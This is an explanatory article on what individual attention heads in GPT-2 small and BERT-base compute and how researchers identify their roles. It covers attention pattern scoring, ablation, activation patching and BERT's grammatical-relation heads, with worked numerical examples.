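# Attention heads in GPT-2 and BERT: what individual heads do and whether the findings generalise

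## What attention heads in GPT-2 and BERT compute

GPT-2 and BERT are language models, neural networks that learn the regularities of text by predicting words. Google researchers released BERT in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Both are transformers, a type of network built around attention heads. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small and BERT-base, the versions whose individual heads researchers have studied most closely, have 144 heads each.

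Since 2019, researchers have assigned roles to many attention heads in GPT-2 and BERT. For example, one head in BERT links direct objects to their verbs, and a group of heads in GPT-2 copies a name from earlier in the sentence. It is harder to determine whether such descriptions apply to language models more widely or only to one set of trained weights.

### Two models with twelve layers of twelve heads

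A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 entries in BERT, about 50,000 in GPT-2). For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. BERT adds a third vector that indicates which of two text segments the token belongs to. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every later component reads from and adds to.

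Twelve layers then act on the stream in order. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which operate in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer writes available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. This description fits GPT-2 better than BERT. In GPT-2, layer normalisation rescales only the copy of the vector that a component reads. BERT rescales the stream itself after each addition, so its stream is not a plain running sum.

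Attention heads are the only components through which one token can influence what the model computes at another, because the feed-forward networks process each position separately. For this reason, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) concentrated on heads in its study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence.

GPT-2 and BERT are trained differently, and as a result their heads can attend to different tokens. GPT-2 predicts the next token. At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and its heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. BERT's heads can attend in both directions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) point out in *BERT* that this would make ordinary next-word training trivial, since each word could indirectly "see itself" through its neighbours. They instead selected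 15% of the tokens in each training sequence at random and trained BERT to recover the originals. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not mask every selected token because the mask token never occurs when people later use the model.

BERT's second training task was to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text or came from somewhere else. The task uses two special tokens. [CLS] stands at the start of every input, and the model makes its prediction from the final vector at that position. [SEP] marks the end of each passage. Heads can attend to these tokens as they can to any word.

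BERT-base and GPT-2 small are nearly the same size. Devlin's team chose BERT-base's dimensions to match OpenAI's first GPT, and GPT-2 small kept the same twelve layers of twelve heads. The difference in direction matters when comparing their heads. Some BERT heads put most of their attention on the next token, which GPT-2 heads cannot do because they have no access to later tokens.

### One head, step by step

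Each head has four weight matrices of its own, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. The head first turns every xᵢ into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

It then scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query at i with the key at j, and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

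sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

Here d is the length of the query vector. In both models it is 64 (768 divided by 12), so the divisor is 8. In BERT the sum over l covers every position in the input; in GPT-2 it stops at position i. The table of weights A is the attention pattern, and each of its rows sums to 1. Finally the head mixes the values according to those weights, and W_O turns the mixture back into a vector of full length, which the head adds to the residual stream:

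hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) gives the same computation but leaves out the divisor and W_O. The divisor is a constant that can be absorbed into W_Q, so omitting it is harmless. Omitting W_O matters more, because that matrix helps determine what reaches the rest of the model.

To illustrate the arithmetic with a toy head, suppose the residual stream has two components instead of 768, and the input is the three tokens "Mary met John". For each token, the head's query is the sum of the two components, its key is the first minus the second, and its value is twice the first plus the second. Queries, keys and values are single numbers, so d is 1 and the divisor has no effect.

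| Token | Residual stream | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| met | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| John | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

At "John" the query is 2, so the scores for the three tokens are 2 × 1 = 2, 2 × (−1) = −2 and 2 × 0 = 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 0.14 and 1.00, which add up to about 8.52. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.867 on "Mary", 0.016 on "met" and 0.117 on "John". The mixture of values is 0.867 × 2 + 0.016 × 1 + 0.117 × 3, or about 2.10. If W_O places this number in the second component, the head's output is (0, 2.10), and the residual stream at "John" goes from (1, 1) to (1, 3.10).

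The same weights give different patterns at the other positions depending on whether the head can attend forwards:

| Attending token | Weights on Mary, met, John if only earlier tokens are visible (GPT-2) | Weights if all tokens are visible (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 1, none, none | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |
| met | 0.881, 0.119, none | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |
| John | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 |

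### Where a head attends and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices do their work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K appear only in the scores, and W_V and W_O only in the output, so the formulas can be regrouped:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The first product is the core of the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second is part of the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends there. In the toy head, the OV product turns the vector for "Mary" into (0, 2), "met" into (0, 1) and "John" into (0, 3). These results don't depend on which token is attending, because the attention pattern only sets how much of each is added to that token's output.

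Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that separating a head's QK and OV circuits is more than tidy algebra, even though both circuits read the same residual stream. They imagine running a model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the simplified, attention-only transformers they studied, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so all the complicated behaviour of a head comes from how it computes where to attend.

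The split also limits what a single head can do, and Elhage's team found these limits in trained one-layer models. A head that attends to "keep" can raise the odds of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Where the head attends depends on both "keep" and the current word, but what it writes depends only on "keep". It must therefore also raise the odds of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at".

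Because of this split, a head's attention pattern alone can mislead us about its role. If we reverse the sign of W_O in the toy head, every attention weight in the tables above stays the same, but the head now writes (0, −2.10) at "John". If the value is instead just the second component of the residual stream, the value of "Mary" is zero, so the head still puts 87% of its attention on "Mary" but receives nothing from it.

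In GPT-2 small, some heads attend to names in the same way but have opposite effects on the output. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three "name mover heads" in the last layers that attend strongly to "Mary" and raise its score. Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Attention patterns do not distinguish the two groups, so Wang and colleagues measured each head's effect on the logits and passed names directly through its OV matrix.

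Attention patterns in later layers also need to be interpreted with caution. In those layers, the residual stream at the position of "Mary" no longer holds only the word "Mary", because earlier heads have added information from other positions and feed-forward layers have transformed it. A head in layer 9 that attends to that position may be using information that an earlier head put there. Earlier heads can also change a later head's queries and keys, and therefore its attention pattern.

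Opinion on how much an attention pattern explains shifted within about a year. In 2019, Clark and colleagues wrote that an attention weight "has a clear meaning", which is how much a word counts towards the next representation of the current one. This correctly describes one step in the formula. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky quoted the sentence in *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), their survey of over 150 studies of BERT, and reported that the view was disputed. They argued that patterns in individual heads cannot fully explain a network with many layers and non-linear steps between them.

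### Two ways of numbering heads

Papers on GPT-2 generally count layers and heads from zero. Wang and colleagues, for example, separate the layer and head numbers with a dot, and their labels run from 0.1 in the first of the model's twelve layers to 11.10 in the last. Many later papers would write their head 5.1 as L5H1.

The usual labels for BERT's heads come from Clark and colleagues, who write the layer number, a hyphen and the head number, as in 8-10 for the head that links direct objects to verbs. They never state whether they count from zero or one. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for visualising BERT's attention, includes a head 0 in its list of heads in layer 5 and refers to Clark's direct-object head as 8-9, so Clark's head numbers start from one. The evidence on layers is weaker because both papers give the layer as 8. Clark's paper mentions heads in "layers 1, 2, 2, 3, and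 6" but never a layer 0, so its layer numbers most likely start from one too. If so, 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer, and software that counts from zero will list it as layer 7, head 9.

Heads in the two models can also be confused because their labels are similar. GPT-2 small's L8H10 belongs to the group of heads that Wang's team found to be involved when the model chooses between names. It has no known connection with BERT's 8-10.

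### What it would mean for a finding to generalise

A claim about a head may extend to other inputs, other training runs or other models. The narrowest extension is to other inputs, where the weights stay the same. A head such as L9H9 that copies names in a set of template sentences may or may not do so in newspaper text. The next is to other training runs, which use the same design and data but a different seed (the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data). A head with the same role may or may not appear again. The widest extension is to models with a different size, training data or design.

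Head numbers don't help with the second and third of these. The output of an attention layer is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives a short proof that swapping the four matrices of any two heads in a layer does not change what the layer computes. Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways, and each layer can be ordered separately, so GPT-2 small has roughly 10¹⁰⁴ equivalent numberings. Which one training produces is an accident of the starting weights. Every downloaded copy of GPT-2 has the same L5H1, and a copy of BERT trained further on a new task normally keeps BERT's numbering because it starts from the same weights, but a model trained from scratch has its own numbering.

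This is a practical problem for people who want to combine two separately trained transformers. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) compares the outputs of every pair of heads, one from each model, to find the best overall matching before merging any weights.

Layer numbers are more informative because layers operate in sequence, so exchanging two of them changes the model. But *LEMON* (2026) notes that an absolute layer number has no fixed meaning across models of different depths. Layer 6 is in the middle of GPT-2 small but near the start of a 48-layer model.

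If a head's position, such as L5H1, doesn't identify the corresponding head in another model, researchers need another way to match heads. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrows an approach from neurophysiology, where no two brains are wired identically and researchers match cell types by gene expression, function, timing and connections. Trott proposes five axes along which heads, or whole circuits, in two models might correspond.

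The first axis is function, where two heads correspond if they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in each model. The second is position, which can be absolute (always layer 3) or relative (always about halfway up). The third is development, the point in training when the head appears, such as after two billion tokens. The fourth is relational, meaning how the head interacts with other components. For example, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token, and one can look for the same pairing in other models.

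The fifth axis, which Trott calls configurational, is whether heads with the same role occupy the same region of weight space. It is the hardest to test, because heads that behave identically can have very different weights. Multiplying the toy head's query weights by ten and dividing its key weights by ten leaves every score unchanged. In a full-sized head, multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix can be cancelled by a matching change to the key weights. Comparing the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V removes this freedom, but Elhage and colleagues point out that, layer normalisation aside, one could still rotate the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Nothing forces two training runs to settle on the same rotation, so comparing their raw weights means little until the two models are aligned.

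Heads can be more consistent on one axis than on another. In Trott's own test of heads that attend to the previous token, timing was far more consistent between training runs than position.

Trott largely accepts the objection that function alone should settle whether two circuits do the same thing, agreeing that function is probably the only axis strictly required. The other axes add detail, and agreement on several of them makes a match more credible. Another objection is that automated tools may soon map each new model from scratch, leaving little need to extrapolate. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms to describe how the maps agree and differ. The reply is fair but partly concedes the objection, because if reliable maps were easy to produce, a theory of generalisation would mainly organise existing results.

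The functional standard is also easy to meet with too little evidence. Trott identified heads by their attention patterns and describes this as necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. A second model may have a head with the right pattern but the opposite effect on the output, like the two GPT-2 heads that attend to a name and lower its score. It may also have a head with the right pattern and effect that contributes so little that removing it changes nothing.

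## How researchers identify what a head does

Where a head attends, what it outputs and whether the model depends on it are separate facts, which researchers measure in different ways. They can read attention patterns just by running the model on some text, but they have to change a head's output and run the model again to test whether the model depends on that head.

### Scoring attention patterns

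Clark and colleagues used each BERT head, without further training, to predict grammatical relations between words. For a given word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the most attention from it. They checked these predictions against Wall Street Journal sentences labelled with grammatical relations, in both directions (from the dependent word to the word it depends on, and back). BERT splits about 8% of the words in these sentences into several tokens. For those words, they added up the attention going to the tokens and averaged the attention coming from them, so that each word's weights still sum to 1.

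A high score may reflect word order rather than grammar. Verbs often come two words before their objects, as in "ate the cake", so the rule "look two words to the left" finds many verbs without using any grammar. Clark's team therefore compared each head with the best fixed-offset rule for the relation. For direct objects, the best rule is right 40.0% of the time and head 8-10 is right 86.8%. For nouns that modify other nouns, such as "stock" in "stock market", head 4-10 reaches 70.4%, but choosing the next word reaches 70.2%.

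Beating the baseline shows that a head's attention follows the relation on that text, but not what the head outputs or whether later layers use it. The score can also overstate how strongly a head attends to the related word, because only the top-ranked word counts. A head that gives the verb 8% of its attention and every other word slightly less scores the same as one that gives the verb 90%.

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, measured the amount of attention instead. For each role, they defined an "attention sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve for a local head, for example, contains the tokens within about two positions of the current one. Their sieve bias score is the average weight on tokens in the sieve divided by the average weight on all tokens:

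sieve bias = (total weight on sieve ÷ tokens in sieve) ÷ (1 ÷ tokens in input)

If a head puts 0.60 of its attention on a two-token sieve in a 20-token input, it averages 0.30 per sieve token and 0.05 per token across the whole input, so its score is 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6. A head that attends equally to every token scores 1.

Pande and colleagues then ran a significance test on 1,000 inputs from each of four language tasks. They assigned a head a role only if they could reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that its mean score was 3 or less. The test matters because scores vary widely between inputs. One head averaged above 3 only because of a minority of very high scores, and it failed the test.

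The threshold of 3 is partly a matter of judgement. Pande's team chose it as the first whole number above the overall mean of about 2.8. Only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, which they took as a sign that the threshold separates heads clearly. However, with 1,000 inputs, most heads would fall clearly above or below almost any threshold. The score also rises with input length, so a head that gives one target token 10% of its attention scores 2 in a 20-token input and 10 in a 100-token input.

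The test used by Pande and colleagues also does not separate grammar from position. They tested each role independently, so a head that only attends to neighbouring words can pass as syntactic. On average, 70.9% of the heads that passed as syntactic also passed as local, since grammatically related words are often close together. Clark's fixed-offset baseline guards against this error.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

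Many researchers had used attention weights to explain individual predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that the weights largely fail to do this. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text word by word in both directions. In these models, a single attention layer weights the BiLSTM's output vectors before the model makes its prediction.

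Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the word's input, and how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. In a BiLSTM, the average rank correlation between attention and the first measure was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both. They suspected that the correlation was lower in the BiLSTM because its vector for each word already contains information from other words.

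They then changed the attention weights of trained models without changing anything else. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the predictions. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the model had attended to "waste", but weights concentrated on entirely different words gave the same prediction. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a few words in a hospital record clearly indicated diabetes.

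Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but disputed the second experiment. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so Jain and Wallace could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single output number, separately for each review. This doesn't show that any trained model would attend that way. Attention was also barely needed on some tasks. For example, a news classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 when all words had equal weights.

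Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, a rival matched the original's F1 score with very different attention. They then gave each set of weights to a simple model that saw every word in isolation:

| Attention weights given to the simple model | F1 on film reviews | F1 on anaemia records |
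|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.873 |
| Original model's weights | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| Rival model's weights | 0.700 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped on both film reviews and anaemia records, so they contained information about which words matter. The rival weights hurt performance on film reviews but helped as much as the originals on anaemia records.

These results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that high attention to a word doesn't prove that the prediction depended on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but conceded that anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction should be cautious. They distinguished faithful explanations, which describe what the model actually did, from plausible ones, which need only make sense to people.

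Later work questioned the use of rival models, which are trained to match the original model's predictions with different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objected that a rival trained to copy every prediction must also copy the original's mistakes, which tends to make its attention similar too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the method on question answering and inference tasks and could not produce rivals with different attention, so such rivals may be easy to find only in simple classification.

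Neither side in 2019 tested transformer heads, but the same mixing occurs in a transformer's later layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a language model told not to use a particular word. The share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it did not. These figures are averages over heads, so individual heads may have differed.

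### Reading a head's output as scores for words

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output directly raises or lowers the scores, or logits, of particular tokens. GPT-2 computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream by that token's vector in the unembedding matrix. The final stream is the sum of every component's output, so researchers can multiply one head's output by the same vector to find its contribution to the logit.

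The toy head from the previous section wrote (0, 2.10) after "Mary met John". If the unembedding vector is (0.2, 1.0) for "yesterday" and (0.5, 0.4) for "today", the head adds 2.10 × 1.0 = 2.10 to the logit of "yesterday" and 2.10 × 0.4 = 0.84 to that of "today", so it contributes 1.26 to the logit difference. GPT-2 rescales the stream just before the unembedding, and researchers usually fix the scale at its value in the original run. The method suits BERT less well, because BERT's stream is not a plain sum.

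Attribution can reveal heads that hurt a prediction as well as heads that help it. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined inputs on which a model failed to predict the capital letter A. Head 10.10 made the largest negative contribution, and projecting its output onto each letter showed that it promoted Q.

Direct logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the model's output. A head in layer 4 may have almost no direct effect and still be essential, because a head in layer 9 uses what it wrote. Attribution is also misleading when later components erase a head's output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports that in the four-layer model GELU-4L, six of the eight heads in layer 2 together remove 90.7% of what head L0H2 writes. Direct attribution would assign L0H2 an effect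 that mostly never reaches the model's output, and would assign the six erasing heads an opposite effect that comes only from removing what L0H2 wrote.

Some studies combine attribution with an intervention. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that places digits in a grid. It used attribution to find heads that lower a digit's score when that digit is already in the column, and then checked them by ablation.

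### Removing a head

In an ablation, the researcher replaces a head's output and measures how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with its output on another text chosen at random.

Mean, zero and resample ablation can give different results. Suppose a head writes 5.1 for some inputs and 4.9 for others, and later layers have adapted to values near 5. Mean ablation writes 5.0 every time, which removes only the difference between inputs. Zero ablation writes a value that the later layers did not receive in training, so it may greatly harm the model's performance even if the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 is irrelevant. Resample ablation always writes a realistic value, but often the wrong one for the current input.

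Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model was using, and spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. To reduce spoofing, they replaced a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model must choose the right name. For the median component, their method did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

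Li and Janson's method was bound to do the least damage, since they chose the constant to minimise it. But the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage in a typical ablation comes from spoofing. The choice of method also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from substituting a component's output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because a reduced model needed more components to keep performing well.

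Mean ablation can miss a head's useful contribution if that contribution is the same for every input, because the head's average output preserves it. If zero ablation hurts performance and mean ablation doesn't, both results can be correct, because the task may depend only on the constant part of the head's output.

If removing a head has a large effect, the model depends on that head for the task, but the result doesn't show what the head computes. A small effect is harder to interpret, partly because backup heads can take over. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little and removing both changes a lot.

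### Moving information between prompts

Activation patching can test the narrower claim that a head carries one particular piece of information. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt and makes "John" the correct next word.

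The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the head's output from the clean run. A third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with the saved output in place of the head's own. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and a common way to express the result is:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and −0.5 in the patched run. The effect is (−0.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 1.5 / 5.0 = 0.30, so this head's output alone closes 30% of the gap.

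Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from the clean run into the corrupted one denoising, and patching in the opposite direction noising. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In their made-up example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by predicting "Prize". If both words are corrupted, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Peace", so denoising misses the head, but noising finds it. When either of two heads can do a job alone, denoising finds both, but noising misses them because corrupting one leaves the other working.

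Patching finds only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can locate where the model handles the person's identity, but not what makes it answer with a country, since both prompts require that.

A patch can also seem to restore a behaviour when it has only disrupted the model. In the example above, the corrupted model strongly favours "John". A patch that disrupts the model enough to remove this preference moves the logit difference from −2.0 to 0, which gives a normalised effect of 2.0 / 5.0 = 0.40. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the score of each name separately.

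Changing one head normally affects every later component. Path patching limits the change to one connection, from a sending head to a chosen receiver. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the researcher takes the sender's output from a second prompt and freezes all other heads at their original outputs, so the change can't pass through them. The researcher records what the receiver would compute, inserts that into a final run of the original prompt and measures the logit difference. If the receiver is the final residual stream, this gives the sender's direct effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns the technique into a formal way of stating where in a model a behaviour is located. But as *The Same But Different* (2024) notes, path patching by itself identifies only which heads are important, so explaining what they do takes further evidence.

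Researchers often reuse an effect measured on one head when they describe a whole circuit. This assumes that the effect stays the same when another head changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption. If head A feeds head B, patching A also changes B, while patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment measures B's effect with A already changed.

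Their test adds the two missing measurements. Suppose replacing B's output lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.0, an effect of 1.0. The researcher then changes A while holding B at its original output, and the logit difference is 1.5. If replacing B's output as well lowers the logit difference to 0.5, B's effect is still 1.0. If the logit difference falls only to 0.9, B's effect has shrunk to 0.6.

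In GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues tested name mover heads together with earlier heads that steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by an average of 2.62% of its typical size across the combinations tested. The largest deviation in a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes, though a comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive. For these pairs, adding the two heads' separate effects therefore approximates their combined effect well. However, the test held the name mover's output fixed, so it doesn't measure whether the earlier head changes that output.

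### Learning which heads to keep

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) assesses all the heads together and needs no matched prompts. It multiplies each head's output by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a gate. It adjusts only the gates, not the model's own weights, to make the model better at predicting the text of a task.

A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. Gates that matter for the task resist the push:

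| Role of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| Interfering | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Irrelevant | Near 1 | Near 0 |

The method was tested on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, not on GPT-2 or BERT. As expected, switching off heads in order of their scores lowered performance for facilitating heads, raised it for interfering heads and left it about the same for irrelevant ones.

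A single fit can misrepresent a head's role. Nam's team repeated the fitting ten times on each model with different random seeds. On grammar tasks, at most 1.5% of heads were facilitating in all ten fits, but between 68% and 73% were facilitating in at least one. The model's weights were identical each time, so the variation came from the fitting. The team concludes that many different sets of heads can perform the same task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Roles were more stable on mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every fit. Even a stable score doesn't show what a head computes.

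### A head that passes the pattern test and fails the ablation test

Suppose a hypothetical BERT head, H, attends from direct objects to their verbs. The word it attends to most is the correct verb 85% of the time, compared with 40% for the best fixed offset, and it easily passes Pande's test. A researcher then applies mean ablation to H and tests how well BERT recovers masked direct objects. Accuracy falls from 62.0% to 61.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

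H does attend from objects to verbs on the text tested, and the ablation doesn't contradict this. The ablation shows that BERT, with its other 143 heads intact, can predict masked objects about equally well without the part of H's output that varies between sentences. It doesn't show that H does nothing or that BERT makes no use of the link between verbs and objects.

Several explanations are possible. H might write almost nothing when it attends to a verb, which the researcher can check by measuring the size of its output. Another head might supply the same information, in which case removing both should do more damage than removing H alone. H might help with a different prediction, such as the preposition that follows the object. The pattern test also used complete sentences, whereas the ablation test hid the object behind a mask token, and H may attend differently from a mask token than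 from the object itself. Until someone has checked these possibilities, the evidence supports the claim that H attends from objects to their verbs, but not the claim that BERT relies on H to connect them.

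## Heads that follow grammatical relations

BERT's head 8-10 closely resembles the hypothetical head H. On the Wall Street Journal sentences that Clark and colleagues used, it links direct objects to their verbs far more accurately than any fixed-offset rule. Some of BERT's other heads do nearly as well on other grammatical relations, but for many relations the best head is only slightly more accurate than a fixed-offset rule.

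The labels in this kind of test come from a dependency parse, which links every word in a sentence except one to the word it depends on. In "She ate the cake", "cake" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "cake" as its determiner. Linguists often call "ate" the "head" of "cake", but they also call it the "parent", which avoids confusion with attention heads.

### Which relations BERT's heads follow

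For each relation, Clark's team reported the best of the 144 heads and the best fixed-offset rule. Their table covers the most common relations and five others that some head predicts well. Here the relations are in order of the head's margin over the rule:

| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object ("ate the *cake*") | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 (2 left) | 46.8 |
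| Determiner ("*the* cake") | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 (1 right) | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary ("*was* eaten") | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 (1 right) | 42.0 |
| Object of a preposition ("in the *garden*") | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 (2 left) | 41.7 |
| Clause as complement ("said she *left*") | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 (2 left) | 36.4 |
| Clause marker ("*because* she left") | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 (2 right) | 36.2 |
| Possessive ("*her* cake") | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 (1 right) | 32.8 |
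| Subject ("*she* left") | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 (1 right) | 13.0 |
| Other auxiliary ("*will* eat") | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 (1 right) | 9.6 |
| Adverb ("*often* eats") | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 (1 right) | 8.6 |
| Verb particle ("gave *up*") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 (1 left) | 7.7 |
| Adjective ("*sweet* cake") | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 (1 right) | 7.3 |
| Preposition ("sat *in*") | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 (1 left) | 4.9 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("*stock* market") | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 (1 right) | 0.2 |

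Seven of the margins over the best offset are above 32 points, and the other seven are 13 points or less. A head's accuracy alone doesn't show how large its margin is. Head 6-7 is almost perfect on verb particles, but always choosing the word to the left is too. Head 8-1 gets fewer than half of the clausal complements right, but that is still about four times as many as the best offset.

Subjects are a surprisingly weak case for such a basic relation. The best head finds the verb for only 58.5% of them.

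Head 4-10 is the best head for four of the relations. For three of them (adjectives, noun compounds, and non-passive auxiliaries), the next word is the parent about 70% of the time, so a head that mostly attended to the next word would do fairly well. That would account for head 4-10's result on noun compounds, but not for its 82.5% accuracy on passive auxiliaries, where the next word is the parent only 40.5% of the time.

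The dependent word attends to its parent in every relation in the table except the one for head 9-6, in which prepositions attend to their objects. In head 8-10, for example, the object attends to the verb, although people often describe this head the other way round. Clark and colleagues suggest that the usual direction is easier because each word has exactly one parent but may have several dependents.

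### One sentence through head 8-10

A puzzle from NACLO (2020), a computational linguistics contest for school students in North America, gives the output of head 8-10 for a sentence with three direct objects. The table lists the word each object is linked to:

| Direct object | Linked verb | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| "sister" (word 4) | "see" (word 2) | 2 words left |
| "me" (word 9) | "see" (word 8) | 1 word left |
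| "book" (word 16) | "reading" (word 13) | 3 words left |

All three links are correct. The best fixed-offset rule, two words to the left, points to the verb only for "sister". For "me" it points to word 7, and for "book" to word 14. The verb "see" occurs twice, and the head links each object to the correct occurrence.

Clark's team ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when choosing the word with the largest weight. They also added up the weights of a split word's tokens, which can change the prediction for a word such as "book". Suppose BERT had split "reading" into two tokens with weights of 0.30 and 0.25, and some other word had a weight of 0.35. Each token's weight is below 0.35, but their sum is 0.55, so "reading" becomes the prediction.

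The other words in a sentence also have to attend somewhere. In head 8-10, words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

### Parsing a whole sentence takes many heads

No single head in BERT-base comes close to parsing whole sentences. The best head, 7-6, finds the parent of 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chooses the next word.

Different heads follow different relations, so Clark and colleagues also tested what the heads contain jointly. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values while the model itself stays fixed. If αᵏᵢⱼ is the weight that head k gives from word i to word j, the probe scores word i as the possible parent of word j by

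score(i, j) = Σₖ (wₖ αᵏᵢⱼ + uₖ αᵏⱼᵢ)

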